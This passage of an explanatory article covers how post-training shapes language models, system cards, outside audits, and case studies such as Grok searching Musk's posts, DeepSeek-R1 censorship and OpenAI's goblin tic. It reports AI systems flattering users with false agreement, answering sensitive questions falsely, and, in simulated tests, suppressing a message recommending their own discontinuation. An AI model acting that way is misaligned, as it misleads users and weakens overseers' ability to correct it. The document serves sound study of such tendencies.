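# Undisclosed behavioural tendencies in post-trained language models and how outside audits detect them

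## How a language model is trained after pretraining, and who examines it

A language model is a computer program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict how a piece of writing continues. Developers of assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude start with such a model and train it further, a stage called post-training, so that it answers questions, follows instructions and declines some requests. Post-training can also leave a model with tendencies that nobody intended, such as flattering users or sounding surer than the evidence allows, and developers' public documents do not always mention them. Researchers outside the companies have developed ways to look for these tendencies. Their work is easier to follow with some knowledge of how post-training works and how much of a finished model outsiders can access.

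### From text prediction to an assistant

In pretraining, the first phase of training, the model works through text, most of it from the web, and repeatedly predicts the next token, which is a word or a fragment of one. The training procedure adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to make the actual next token more likely. The result is a base model, which continues text and does little else. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives an example from Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. Prompted with "The president of the united states in 2006 was", the base model supplies George W. Bush's name, then continues with text about the governor of Florida, an executive order and the rights of plant breeders. Tülu 3 405B, which the Allen Institute for AI made by post-training the same Llama model, gives Bush's name and his dates in office, then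 stops.

The standard recipe for turning a base model into an assistant comes from OpenAI. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) turned the base model GPT-3 into an assistant they called InstructGPT. They hired about 40 contractors, who wrote good answers to about 13,000 prompts, some from OpenAI's customers and some from the contractors themselves. They then trained GPT-3 on these examples, a step known as supervised fine-tuning. The objective is still to predict the next token, but the training text now consists of prompts with answers, and developers usually count the model's errors only on the answers.

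Supervised fine-tuning teaches a model the form of an answer, but not which of two passable answers is better or what to avoid. To teach that, OpenAI had the contractors rank between four and nine answers to the same prompt from best to worst. Each ranking produced between six and 36 pairwise comparisons, and the contractors worked through about 33,000 prompts.

No team of contractors could judge every answer a model produces during training, so OpenAI used the rankings to build an automatic substitute, a reward model. This is a second language model, altered so that it takes in a prompt and an answer and returns a single number. The method of fitting it rests on the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons. If the reward model gives answer A the score r_A and answer B the score r_B, then the predicted probability that a person prefers A is

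P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

If two answers have equal scores, the predicted probability that the contractor prefers either one is 50%. If one answer scores a point higher, its probability is 73%, and if it scores two points higher, 88%. Only the difference enters the formula, so adding ten to every score would change no prediction. For each pair in the data, the training procedure computes this probability and adjusts the reward model to make the contractor's choice more probable. The adjustment is large if the reward model had scored the rejected answer higher, and very small if it had already scored the chosen answer much higher.

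Reward models fit human preferences only roughly. OpenAI's contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time, so the data contain a good deal of noise. In a separate test, reward models predicted the choices of contractors whose rankings they had trained on with 72% accuracy, and those of other contractors with 70%. Ouyang and colleagues also stress that these preferences are mainly those of the contractors and OpenAI's own researchers, not "human values" at large.

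The last step is reinforcement learning, which needs no further human labels. The model answers prompts from a set of about 31,000, and the reward model scores each answer. The training procedure then makes high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely, while a penalty keeps the model close to its starting point. The score is called the reward signal, and the three steps together are called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In 85% of comparisons, contractors preferred the answers of the full-sized InstructGPT, a GPT-3 model with 175 billion weights trained this way, to those of the original GPT-3. They even preferred the answers of an InstructGPT version with 1.3 billion weights to those of the full-sized GPT-3.

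### Many reward signals at once

Developers have since added more stages and training signals. Tülu 3, from 2024, went through supervised fine-tuning on about a million examples, then training on about a million pairs of answers, and finally a short round of reinforcement learning on tasks, such as mathematics problems, where a program can check the answer. Lambert, who worked on Tülu 3, says the name for this last method, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, comes from that project. The method has grown quickly since. By 2026 some developers were training several specialist models, each with its own reinforcement learning, and then training one final model to reproduce what the specialists do. Kimi K3 drew on nine specialists and DeepSeek V4 on more than ten.

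Many qualities that developers want, such as tact, have no automatic check, so another language model often judges them in place of a human. It compares or grades answers, sometimes against a rubric for the particular prompt, and developers use its judgements in training just as they would a human contractor's. The reward in a current system therefore usually combines several signals. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists the questions behind the company's own reward: whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, whether they follow the company's published rules for model behaviour, and whether users like them. OpenAI adds that the choice and weighting of signals shape the model's behaviour, and that each signal "has its quirks".

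Outsiders rarely learn what the weights are. Lambert says the makers of the most complex models have not published full details of their training. Much of what researchers know about post-training comes from open projects like Tülu.

### What can change after training

An assistant's behaviour depends on both its training and its system prompt, a text that the company running the product normally inserts before the first message of a conversation. The prompt may give the date, describe the product, set a tone or correct an unwanted behaviour. It is quick to change because it does not alter the model's weights, and it affects behaviour only in conversations that include it.

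Anthropic's *System prompts*, a page of its documentation, says that Claude's apps put a system prompt at the start of every conversation and that the company revises this prompt from time to time. The revisions do not apply to the API, the interface through which programmers send inputs to the model directly. Anthropic publishes one version of the core prompt for each current model. Some chats, including those with web search switched on, use other versions, which it does not publish.

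One or two lines of instructions can affect a model's results. In April 2026 Anthropic added an instruction to Claude Code, its programming tool, to keep final answers to 100 words unless the task needed more, and text between steps to 25 words. Weeks of internal testing had found no harm. After users complained of worse results, the company ran a broader set of tests, found a 3% drop on one of them, and withdrew the instruction four days after introducing it. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces other complaints from the same period to a lower default for how long the model reasons before answering, and to a bug that kept deleting its earlier reasoning. None of the three changes affected the API, so a researcher who tested the same models through it in those weeks would have missed the problems users were reporting.

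Developers also replace a model's weights without changing its name. Between May 2024 and early May 2025, OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, each with new post-training. The April 2025 update made the model noticeably more flattering. OpenAI had not announced it in advance because it expected the difference to be subtle. After users complained, the company edited the system prompt on a Sunday night, and on Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about a day. Users had three configurations of "GPT-4o" within a week. The model runs on OpenAI's servers, so none of this required a change on users' devices.

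A test result therefore applies to a particular model version, prompt and date. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) warn in *Frontier AI Auditing* that an auditor's conclusion can be accurate when reached but misleading within days or weeks.

### System cards

The main public account of a new model's behaviour is its system card, the developer's report on the model's testing, behaviour and risks. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, runs to more than 200 pages and covers topics including biological weapons, political even-handedness and invented facts. Anthropic ran most of the evaluations in-house. The subsection on the training process describes post-training in one sentence, which states the aim (behaviour in line with Anthropic's written "constitution" for Claude) but names no reward signals. Elsewhere, the card reports that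 crowd workers still choose between answers for the company, and a later chapter reviews problems in the training environments.

Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 share the same weights. Fable, the public version, has extra safeguards against dangerous uses, while Mythos is available only to vetted customers. Anthropic marks which version each result in the card describes. A snapshot, or checkpoint, is a copy of the model saved at one point in training, and the results come from the final snapshot unless Anthropic notes otherwise. The model handled harmful requests better in Anthropic's consumer app, where the system prompt includes safety instructions.

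System cards go out of date quickly. Anthropic launched Fable 5.2 on 9 November (*Claude Platform release notes*, 2026), ten weeks after the card for 5.1. OpenAI revised its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) on three days in the month it was published, once to correct health scores that a misconfigured test had produced. Cards usually accompany big launches, so a smaller update to an existing model may not have one.

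Simula, a Norwegian research institute, compared Anthropic's system card for the earlier Fable 5 and Mythos 5 with cards from OpenAI and Google. In *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Simula concluded that outsiders cannot reproduce several of Anthropic's strongest results because they depend on internal test software, very large amounts of computing power or configurations that the public API does not offer. Simula found similar practices at the other two companies and judged Anthropic more forthcoming on some points.

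### Who tests a model, and with what access

The developer's own staff test a model first. They can work with unreleased checkpoints and training records, and their findings can delay a launch. In 2025 OpenAI described a routine of automated test sets, long conversations between experienced staff and the new model, safety tests, and a trial with a small share of users. The weakness of such testing is that the company is judging its own product.

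A developer may also invite outsiders to examine a model before release. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, examined Mythos 5.1 for its ability to speed up AI research, and the security firm Gray Swan worked with OpenAI to test how well GPT-6 Astra resists malicious instructions hidden in material it reads. Diakopoulos (2026) points out in *Auditing AI Behavior* that outsiders can take part at this stage only by invitation or where the law requires it. The invitation normally comes with a contract that gives the developer some influence over what the tester examines and publishes.

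Testers whom the developer has not invited must wait for the release and use the public product. Academics and journalists often work this way, and according to Brundage and colleagues, most outside assessments today rely on public information and public products. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, write that the product's safeguards can hide what the underlying model would do, and that query limits can leave too few answers for sound statistics. They are concerned with dangerous abilities. For studying how an assistant treats ordinary people, the public product has an advantage because it is what those people use. Invited and uninvited testers both count as external auditors.

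Specialists sort the access a tester has into three levels. Charnock and colleagues take theirs from Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*:

- Black-box access lets a tester send inputs to the model and read its outputs, and nothing more.
- Grey-box access adds a limited view of the model's internals, such as the probabilities it assigns to possible next words or some of its internal activity.
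- White-box access opens the whole model, including its weights and internal activity, and lets the tester train it further.

The term "grey-box" has no settled meaning. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) reserves it for an investigator who has the logs and system prompts of a deployed product but cannot see inside the model, which is the position of a business that builds on another company's model. The paper also defines white-box access more strictly, to include the training data and the record of how the developer produced the model. By that definition, an outsider does not have white-box access to a model with freely downloadable weights, such as Llama 3.1, unless its developer also publishes these.

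## What makes a behavioural tendency undisclosed

Auditors first need to know what would count as a finding. A model has a behavioural tendency if it is more likely to act in a certain way across some range of situations. The tendency is undisclosed if the developer's public documents do not report it. Both parts of this definition are harder to apply than they sound.

### A probability over a range of situations

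Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, is an open-weight model, meaning that anyone can download its weights. In November 2025 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, CAISI, asked it politically sensitive questions in four languages and measured how many of the Chinese Communist Party's talking points its answers agreed with. The average was about 26% in Chinese, 7% in English and very low in Spanish and Arabic. A test with equal numbers of Chinese and English questions would therefore give a figure of 16.5%. If nine questions in ten were in English, the same model would score 8.9%. In general, if p is the rate of a behaviour in one kind of situation and w is that situation's share of the test, then

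overall rate = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ

and whoever writes the test chooses the shares. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, criticise current evaluations for reporting single scores of this kind. A claim about a tendency has to name its situations. Another researcher can check that Kimi agrees with the Party more often in Chinese than in English, but "9% pro-Beijing" means little by itself.

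The word "raised" calls for a comparison, which may be with another model, with the base model, or with the same model in other circumstances. At the UK AI Security Institute, Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026), in *Propensity Inference*, compared models with themselves. They built 11 simulated work settings in which a model could do something people would disapprove of, such as suppressing a message that recommended discontinuing it, and varied 12 features of each. From more than 600,000 runs of 23 models they estimated the effect of each feature with the formula

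P(model takes the action) = 1 / (1 + e^−(b + c₁ + … + c₁₂))

where b fixes a model's starting rate in a given setting and each c is the push from one feature. The formula measures effects in odds. Doubling the odds takes a behaviour from 1% to 2%, or from 33% to 50%. The team prefers this scale to percentage points because a rise from 1% to 5% is a much bigger change in behaviour than a rise from 50% to 54%.

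A single strange answer shows only that a model can behave that way, and is a poor basis for explaining why. In the first versions of the Institute's tests, the models typically did nothing wrong, so the team reworked the tests until some misbehaviour appeared. Suppose a researcher does this with a scenario in which the model faces replacement, then removes the threat and sees less misbehaviour. The drop is weak evidence of self-preservation, because the researcher had settled on a version that happened to produce a lot of misbehaviour, and almost any change to it would probably lower the rate. Järviniemi and colleagues reduced the risk of misreading such a drop by testing their revisions on randomly chosen variants of a scenario and randomly chosen models.

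Tendencies also differ from capabilities. Romero, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement*, define a capability as what a system can do and a propensity, their word for a tendency, as what it tends to do. More of a capability helps, or at least does no harm, whereas a model can have too much or too little of a tendency. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues illustrate this with a model that likes the colour red and has to pick the fuller of two pots. If the red pot holds $100 and the blue one $101, even a slight preference for red leads to the wrong choice. If the blue pot holds $200, only a strong preference does. They make the chance of success proportional to the product of two S-shaped curves:

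σ(a(θ − b_low)) × σ(a(b_high − θ)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^−x)

Here θ is the strength of the tendency, b_low and b_high are the limits of the range where it does no damage, and a sets how sharply success falls off outside that range. If there is no upper limit, the second curve equals 1 and the formula reduces to the standard one for a capability.

A model that will not discuss a subject may know nothing about it, which is different from a tendency to withhold what it knows. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* reports that Chinese open-weight models often refuse questions about the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests, deflect them or answer falsely, but sometimes answer correctly. The correct answers show that these models have the knowledge, so their refusals are a tendency.

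### Instructions and filters

In February 2025, users of Grok 3, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, found a line in its system prompt telling it to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. A model that follows such a line is obeying an instruction, so the behaviour should stop when the line is removed. Users could find the line because xAI lets the public see Grok's prompts, and the company removed it after they complained. xAI's chief engineer, Igor Babuschkin, blamed an employee who had come from OpenAI and had not yet "fully absorbed xAI's culture" (Fortune, 2025).

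Software around a model can also produce behaviour that the model lacks. *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?* (2026) describes 20 questions about company reports that Kimi K2.6 refused through Moonshot's own service but answered through a reseller, NanoGPT. Eight of them concerned Kweichow Moutai, a state-owned company whose annual report quotes a speech by Xi Jinping. Six concerned Nintendo, whose report contains nothing politically sensitive. The refusals apparently came from a filter, but an auditor who used only Moonshot's service would have attributed them to the model.

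Sometimes the prompt and the training both contribute to a behaviour. In July 2025 Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler", and xAI blamed lines in the prompt. Willison (2025), a programmer who blogs about AI, relayed Ian Bicking's argument that a small change to the prompt could not push other companies' models that far. If Bicking is right, the prompt triggered the behaviour, but training had made Grok unusually susceptible to such prompts.

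### What the developer knew and what it published

A tendency can be missing from a developer's documents for several reasons. These can be sorted by what the developer knew and what it published.

| Case | What the developer knew | What it published | Is it at fault? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown | Nobody there had noticed the tendency | Nothing | Only if reasonable testing would have found it |
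| Suspected, not investigated | Staff had grounds to look and did not | Nothing, or a note that testing was limited | Depends on how likely and how serious the harm was |
| Known, but omitted or put vaguely | Staff had observed it | Nothing a reader could recognise it by | Usually, if it matters to users |
| Intended, not announced | The developer trained the model to do it | Nothing | Depends on the purpose and on who bears the cost |

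Nobody can test a model in every situation, so a company that misses something after a reasonable search has done nothing wrong. It is harder to judge a company that has reason to suspect a tendency but has not tested for it. *Uncensored Is Not Unbiased* (2026) quotes NVIDIA's bias statement for one of its models, in which the company says it tested for unwanted bias only in English and does not claim parity across languages. The paper also cites an earlier test in which switching between Chinese and English changed what 15 of 17 chat models said about Taiwan's sovereignty, so a similar difference in NVIDIA's model would not be surprising. Readers of the statement know that NVIDIA did not test other languages, but not how the model behaves in them. A developer may also know of a change and misjudge its size, as OpenAI did with the flattering GPT-4o update.

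Leaving a known tendency out of a system card is not always a fault, since a card that listed every habit of a model would be useless. The omission is a fault when the tendency would change what a sensible user does with the model. When a tendency is intended, the developer may have good reason to withhold details, such as exactly which requests for help with weapons trigger a refusal. But a developer that secretly gave some customers worse answers would be deceiving them. xAI rules out something close to this in its card for Grok 4.6, where it promises never to silently lower the model's intelligence or switch to another model.

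Outsiders usually cannot tell which case they are looking at, because the evidence is in a company's records and its employees' memories. Diakopoulos distinguishes audits of a model, which typically compare inputs with outputs, from audits of governance, which may trace who knew what and when. White-box access does not solve this problem. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) train a public model to copy a suspect model's internal activity on ordinary prompts, then look for prompts on which the two still differ. The method found prompts related to behaviours that researchers had planted, and others related to political censorship in Alibaba's Qwen2.5. A large difference suggests that the suspect model is doing something unusual on those prompts, whether or not anyone intended it.

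A developer is also made up of many people. One employee deliberately added the line about Musk and Trump to Grok 3's prompt, and according to Babuschkin, Musk had no part in it, so it is unclear whether xAI intended the behaviour.

### Grok 4 and Elon Musk's opinions

xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July 2025. Within two days users had noticed that it looked up Musk's opinions before answering political questions. The data scientist Jeremy Howard found that 54 of the 64 citations in one answer about Israel and Palestine concerned Musk, a count that appears in MacRumors' *Grok 4 'Truth-Seeking' AI Consults Musk's Stance on Sensitive Topics* (2025). Willison (2025), in *Grok*, saw the same thing on his first attempt. He asked the model which side it supported and requested a one-word answer. Its visible reasoning included a search of X, Musk's social network, for Musk's own posts on the conflict,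 and it answered "Israel".

Several people reproduced the behaviour on subjects including abortion and immigration, so it was not a one-off error. The Decoder reports that Grok did not refer to Musk when someone asked for the best type of mango. Nor did it always consult him on political questions. When another user asked Willison's question, Grok searched for its own earlier statements instead and answered "Palestine". When Willison asked whom *one* should support, it ran five searches and wrote a long comparison of the two sides. The tendency seems to have occurred when users asked for the model's own opinion on a contested subject, though there were too few trials to estimate how often.

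The system prompt does not explain the behaviour either. When Willison asked Grok for its prompt, it recited one that called for sources representing all sides and did not mention Musk. A model can misreport its prompt, but xAI's explanation, posted on 15 July, is consistent with what Willison found. According to xAI, the model reasoned that as an AI it had no opinion but, knowing that xAI had made it, searched for what the company or Musk had said "to align itself with the company". Willison had guessed much the same and thought there was a good chance the behaviour was unintended. To fix this, xAI added a line to the prompt telling Grok to answer from its own analysis, not from the stated beliefs of past Grok, Musk or xAI. This did not change the weights, so the tendency could return wherever the line is missing.

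xAI had released Grok 4 without a system card. *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports* (Nolan, 2025), published in Fortune on 17 July, reported that xAI had not answered questions about whether a card existed or would appear. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, the company had signed commitments that included disclosing its models' capabilities and risk assessments. Dan Hendrycks, who advises xAI on safety, said it had tested Grok 4 for dangerous capabilities but gave no results. Such tests would probably have missed the model's searches for Musk's posts, since looking up someone's posts requires no dangerous capability. Samuel Marks, a researcher at xAI's competitor Anthropic, called the lack of a report "reckless" and cited the searches as an example of undocumented behaviour.

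xAI's card is dated 20 August, six weeks after the launch, and was the company's first, according to AI Lab Watch's *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*. xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) has a section on "concerning propensities", which gives a dishonesty rate of 0.43, an average political bias of 0.36 on a scale from 0 to 1, and a sycophancy rate of 0.07. It does not mention the searches, and its tests do not look for them. The sycophancy test checks whether the model gives way to a wrong answer that the user suggests, not whether it defers to its owner. For political bias, xAI asks paired questions, such as whether conservatives are more violent than liberals and the reverse, and has another model compare the tone of the answers. These scores are for the API, whereas Willison found the searches in the consumer product. The card also credits instructions in the system prompt with sharply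 reducing deception and political bias, but it prints only one score for each, so a reader cannot see how large the reduction was.

On this evidence, xAI did not know about the tendency at launch. That conclusion relies on xAI's word, because the company had published no record of its earlier tests. By mid-July it had acknowledged the tendency on X, yet in August it left the tendency out of the card. Its later cards have no obvious place for reporting such a tendency. xAI organises the safety assessment in its *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) around malicious use and loss of control, and it describes the primary purpose of the Grok 4.5 card as detailing capabilities.

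### Political censorship in DeepSeek-R1

The case for intention is much stronger for political refusals in Chinese models. In *R1dacted*, Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) audited R1, an open-weight model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. They used 1,965 articles that had disappeared from the Chinese internet to define 96 categories of sensitive topic, then gathered questions on these topics from GPT-4o, Twitter and Reddit. To separate political censorship from ordinary caution, they dropped any question that at least one of three American models flagged as unsafe. OpenAI's o3-mini-high had also refused about 83% of the prompts in an existing collection of 1,156 on sensitive Chinese subjects, because many of them asked for something harmful.

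Finally, the team kept only the questions that R1 censored, about 10,030. On 97.3% of them, R1 skipped its usual written reasoning and gave a stock answer favourable to China. It refused to answer the rest. Because the team kept only censored questions, these percentages describe the form the censorship took, not how often it occurred.

Pan and Xu (2026), in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, measured how often nine models refused to answer 145 questions about Chinese politics, asking each model every question 100 times. When asked in Chinese, DeepSeek's model refused about 36% of the time and GPT-4o never did. The gap between Chinese and other models was much smaller on 30 less sensitive topics, so a general difference in caution or ability cannot fully explain the gap on the 145 questions.

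R1's censorship persists when people run the model on their own computers, so a filter on DeepSeek's servers cannot be the only cause. Chinese law provides evidence that the censorship was intended. Rules in force since August 2023 require generative AI to uphold "core socialist values", forbid content that harms the nation's image, and require companies to pass a security assessment before offering a service to the public. Developers must also maintain a library of at least 10,000 keywords, according to the research institute CEIAS, and the lists are not public. Pan and Xu do not go as far as saying that the rules caused the refusals. ChatGLM, released before the rules took effect, refused only 10% of the time, but they note that its academic origins could also explain the low rate.

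Some of the slant may be unintentional, since decades of censorship have left gaps in the Chinese text that models learn from. *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (2026) screened 46 models and found one from outside China, Amazon's Nova, that treated questions sensitive to the Communist Party very differently from matched questions, possibly because of its training data. Not every Chinese model follows the Party's position. GLM-5.3 Flash answered yes when Ozerov (2026), in *How pro-China are Chinese models?*, asked it whether China violates human rights.

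R1's censorship is an unannounced tendency that DeepSeek probably intended, although the company has not admitted this. People who follow Chinese politics expect censorship, and the regulations are public, but a user in Brazil cannot learn from them which questions will bring a stock answer. When CBS News asked Alibaba about similar behaviour in Qwen, the company did not respond.

### Page 150, or a line in a prompt

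It is better to count a tendency as disclosed even if the developer describes it accurately only on page 150 of a system card, which could easily happen with cards as long as Anthropic's. Almost no user will read that far, and a company could bury bad news there on purpose. But journalists, competitors and auditors do read system cards, and the description shows that the company knew about the tendency. Whether the company told the people affected is better judged separately. A summary on page 2 that gives the opposite impression would still be misleading.

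A disclosure should name the behaviour, the situations in which it occurs and the model version, so that a reader could test for it. These details matter more than where the disclosure appears in a document. "The model may show political bias" is inadequate even on the first page, because it doesn't specify the situations or the model version.

Disclosing an instruction in a system prompt is not the same as disclosing a tendency. Anyone who read the line in Grok 3's prompt could see exactly what the model had been told to do. The line xAI added to Grok 4's prompt, which tells the model not to rely on Musk's beliefs, suggests that it had been doing so, but readers have to guess when, how often, and whether the instruction works. xAI's post of 15 July explained when, which disclosed the tendency at least to people who saw the post. Other companies' published prompts may reveal less, because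 they are not always the ones in use, as with Claude's web-search chats.

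## How post-training creates tendencies nobody intended

Reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more common, along with any traits that tend to accompany high scores. These include traits the developer never thought about, such as a turn of phrase or a habit of agreeing. The size of the effect depends on the score advantage of answers with the trait and on how tightly training keeps the model to its starting point. It can be calculated by hand with a short formula.

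### What a small advantage in score does

Take a single prompt. Let π₀(y) be the probability that the model gives answer y before reinforcement learning, and r(y) the reward model's score for that answer. Training looks for new probabilities π(y) that earn a high average score without moving too far from the old ones, so it tries to maximise

(average of r under π) − β × KL(π, π₀)

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of log(π(y)/π₀(y)) over the new model's answers, where π(y) and π₀(y) are the probabilities that the new and old models give to answer y. It is zero if the new probabilities equal the old ones and positive otherwise. β sets how heavily training penalises this divergence.

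The best solution multiplies each old probability by exp(r(y)/β), then divides by the total, Z, so that the probabilities again add up to 1:

π*(y) = π₀(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

To see why this is the best, take logarithms, which gives r(y) = β log(π*(y)/π₀(y)) + β log Z. Putting this expression for r into the objective reduces it to

β log Z − β × KL(π, π*)

The first term does not depend on π. The second is a penalty that is zero only when π equals π*, so π* is the only optimal set of probabilities.

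Now suppose that 5% of the model's answers contain some stylistic feature, such as a pet metaphor, and that answers with the feature score d points higher than answers without it, all else being equal. Z cancels out of the odds, which leaves

new odds = old odds × exp(d/β)

With β = 0.1, an advantage of 0.05 multiplies the feature's odds by 1.65 and raises its share from 5% to about 8%. An advantage of 0.3 multiplies the odds by 20 and raises the share to about 51%.

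These advantages are small. If the scores are on the Bradley–Terry scale, a gap of 0.05 means that people prefer the answer with the feature in 51.2% of comparisons, and a gap of 0.3 means 57.4%. The contractors who trained InstructGPT disagreed on about a quarter of pairs, so a preference this small would be hard to spot in such data unless someone was looking for that particular feature. Yet it can make an occasional mannerism appear in half of all answers.

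Halving β to 0.05 weakens the penalty, so the same two advantages raise the share further, to about 12% and 95%. A developer who weakens the penalty to get more of the qualities it wants will also get more of the metaphor.

The formula multiplies a feature's starting frequency, so a feature that never appears stays at zero. With an advantage of 0.3, a feature that starts in one answer out of 10,000 reaches one in 500. That is a twentyfold increase, but a person reading a few dozen answers would probably miss it.

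Real training differs from the formula in several ways. The formula assumes that the probability of each answer to each prompt can be set independently, but training adjusts weights that all prompts share, so a change meant for one kind of conversation can affect others. The model also learns only from answers it produces during training, which stops long before reaching the ideal solution. The reward model is trained on a limited number of comparisons, and its scores become less reliable as the new model's answers grow less like those in its data. Current assistants also go through several stages of training with several rewards. The formula therefore predicts the direction of a change, and how steeply it responds to the reward, better than it predicts the final percentage.

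### From biased preferences to sycophancy

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, use the same formula to work out when a bias in people's preferences becomes a stronger bias in the model. They define sycophancy as agreement with a false belief that the user has stated or implied. (They define β inversely, as the strength of the push towards reward, but the results here use the definition above.)

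Suppose a user's message contains such a belief, and a share p of the model's answers agree with it before reinforcement learning. Let m₁ be the average of exp(r/β) over the agreeing answers, and m₀ the average over the answers that correct the user. Then

change in the share that agrees = p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / Z

Sycophancy grows if m₁ is larger than m₀ and shrinks if it is smaller. When the penalty is strong, exp(r/β) is close to 1 + r/β, so sycophancy grows if agreeing answers have the higher average score. When the penalty is weak, the exponential gives much more weight to the highest scores. A few flattering answers with exceptional scores can then increase sycophancy even though corrections score better on average, which is the opposite of what a developer who compared only the averages would expect. If the model almost always corrects the user at the start, the factor p(1 − p) is close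 to zero and there is little sycophancy to amplify.

The gap in scores between agreeing answers and corrections comes from the comparisons in the reward model's training data that pair the two. If the Bradley–Terry model describes the raters' preferences exactly, the difference in mean score equals the average, over these pairs, of the log odds that a rater prefers the agreeing answer. If Bradley–Terry fits only roughly, the raters' bias still carries over to the scores as long as it is large enough compared with the error.

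How often raters prefer agreement does not by itself determine whether training makes a model more sycophantic. Suppose raters prefer the agreeing answer 60% of the time in nine pairs out of ten, but only 1% of the time in the tenth, where the flattery is grotesque. The agreeing answer wins 54% of all comparisons, but its average log-odds of winning is about −0.09, because the one large loss outweighs the nine narrow wins. With a strong penalty, training on these preferences would make the model slightly less sycophantic.

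Shapira and colleagues tested how often real reward models favour agreement, using factual questions that included a user's mistaken guess. In one, the user asks whether muscle can turn into fat if you stop exercising, and says they think so but aren't sure. For each prompt, Shapira and colleagues generated 64 answers with instructions to support the user and 64 with instructions to be accurate, then scored them with three public reward models. On roughly 30–40% of prompts, the agreeing answers scored higher on average. The rate was similar for all three models, although the largest had more than ten times as many weights as the smallest.

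The different instructions may also have changed the style of the answers, for example by making the agreeing ones more encouraging, and the team did not control for length or tone. Some of the gap may therefore reflect a preference for encouragement. On the remaining 60–70% of prompts, the reward favoured the truthful answer, so training could make a model more honest on most questions and less honest on a large minority.

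In a second experiment, the team tested whether the score gap predicts behaviour. They drew several answers from a model trained with supervised fine-tuning but not reinforcement learning, and kept the one the reward model scored highest. Drawing more answers selects more strongly for reward. As the number grew, sycophancy became more common on prompts where the reward favoured agreement and less common where it favoured correction. This was a fair test of the prediction because the team had measured the gap on answers from a different model. The same model was also more sycophantic after reinforcement learning than before it.

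Raters may prefer agreement because they find it kinder or because they share the user's mistake. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the problem is worse when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answer, but have not tested this. ChatGPT's thumbs-up button works that way, and OpenAI had given such ratings a lot of weight before the flattering GPT-4o update, according to Infobae's *ChatGPT gratis responde más corto y adula menos* (2026).

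The correction they propose is to subtract a penalty λ from the score of any answer that agrees with a false belief, where

λ = β × log(m₁/m₀), or zero if that is negative

They prove that, of all the models no more sycophantic than the starting model, this gives the one closest to what ordinary training would produce. In the pet metaphor example, λ equals d, so the penalty cancels the advantage. Because a separate penalty for every prompt would be impractical, they also derive a version with one penalty for all prompts.

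They have not trained a model with this penalty. To use it, a developer would need software that recognises agreement, including agreement by tone or selective emphasis, and would need to know which beliefs are false. The model might also learn to agree in ways the software misses. The penalty only prevents sycophancy from increasing, so any that the model already had would remain.

*Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) argues that correcting one feature of answers, such as length, shifts the pressure of training onto other features. A recent update to ChatGPT is a reminder to check for this. On 29 October 2026, OpenAI gave users of the free version a revised GPT-6 Luna that writes shorter and less flattering answers. According to Infobae, OpenAI's report shows that the new version made more factual errors than the one from three weeks earlier on all six measures, and that its score on a set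 of health questions fell from 50.4 to 48.2, even after an adjustment for length. It still made fewer errors than the August model. The cause is not public, so the declines may have nothing to do with a shift in training pressure.

### OpenAI's goblins

On 29 April 2026 OpenAI explained why its models had started comparing things to goblins, gremlins and other small creatures. The side effect was harmless, but the explanation is the fullest public account of a side effect and its cause. Mother Jones' *Sam Altman's ChatGPT Couldn't Stop Obsessing Over Goblins* (2026) quotes some of the phrases users had reported, including "because ovens are filthy little goblins".

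OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) dates the first clear sign that ChatGPT was using the word "goblin" more often to November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1. Users had complained that the model was oddly familiar with them, and staff were checking it for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had noticed "goblin" a few times asked them to include it in the check. They found that ChatGPT's use of the word had risen by 175% since the launch, and its use of "gremlin" by 52%. OpenAI does not say how common the words were before. It did not find the increases especially alarming at the time.

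The creatures became much harder to ignore with GPT-5.4, in March 2026. Gizmodo's *'The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us'* reports that some users complained of seeing "goblin" in "almost every conversation". OpenAI investigated again and found that the word was concentrated among people who had chosen "Nerdy", one of the personalities ChatGPT offered. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses and 66.7% of its uses of "goblin". These figures imply that the word was nearly 80 times as frequent in a Nerdy response as in any other. The remaining third of uses appeared in conversations with people who had not chosen Nerdy.

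The personality's system prompt told the model to "undercut pretension through playful use of language". That would explain some whimsy, but hardly a preference for goblins. Staff then used Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, to compare answers the model had produced during reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same task that contained neither word. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style stood out, scoring the answers with either word higher in 76.2% of the datasets they examined.

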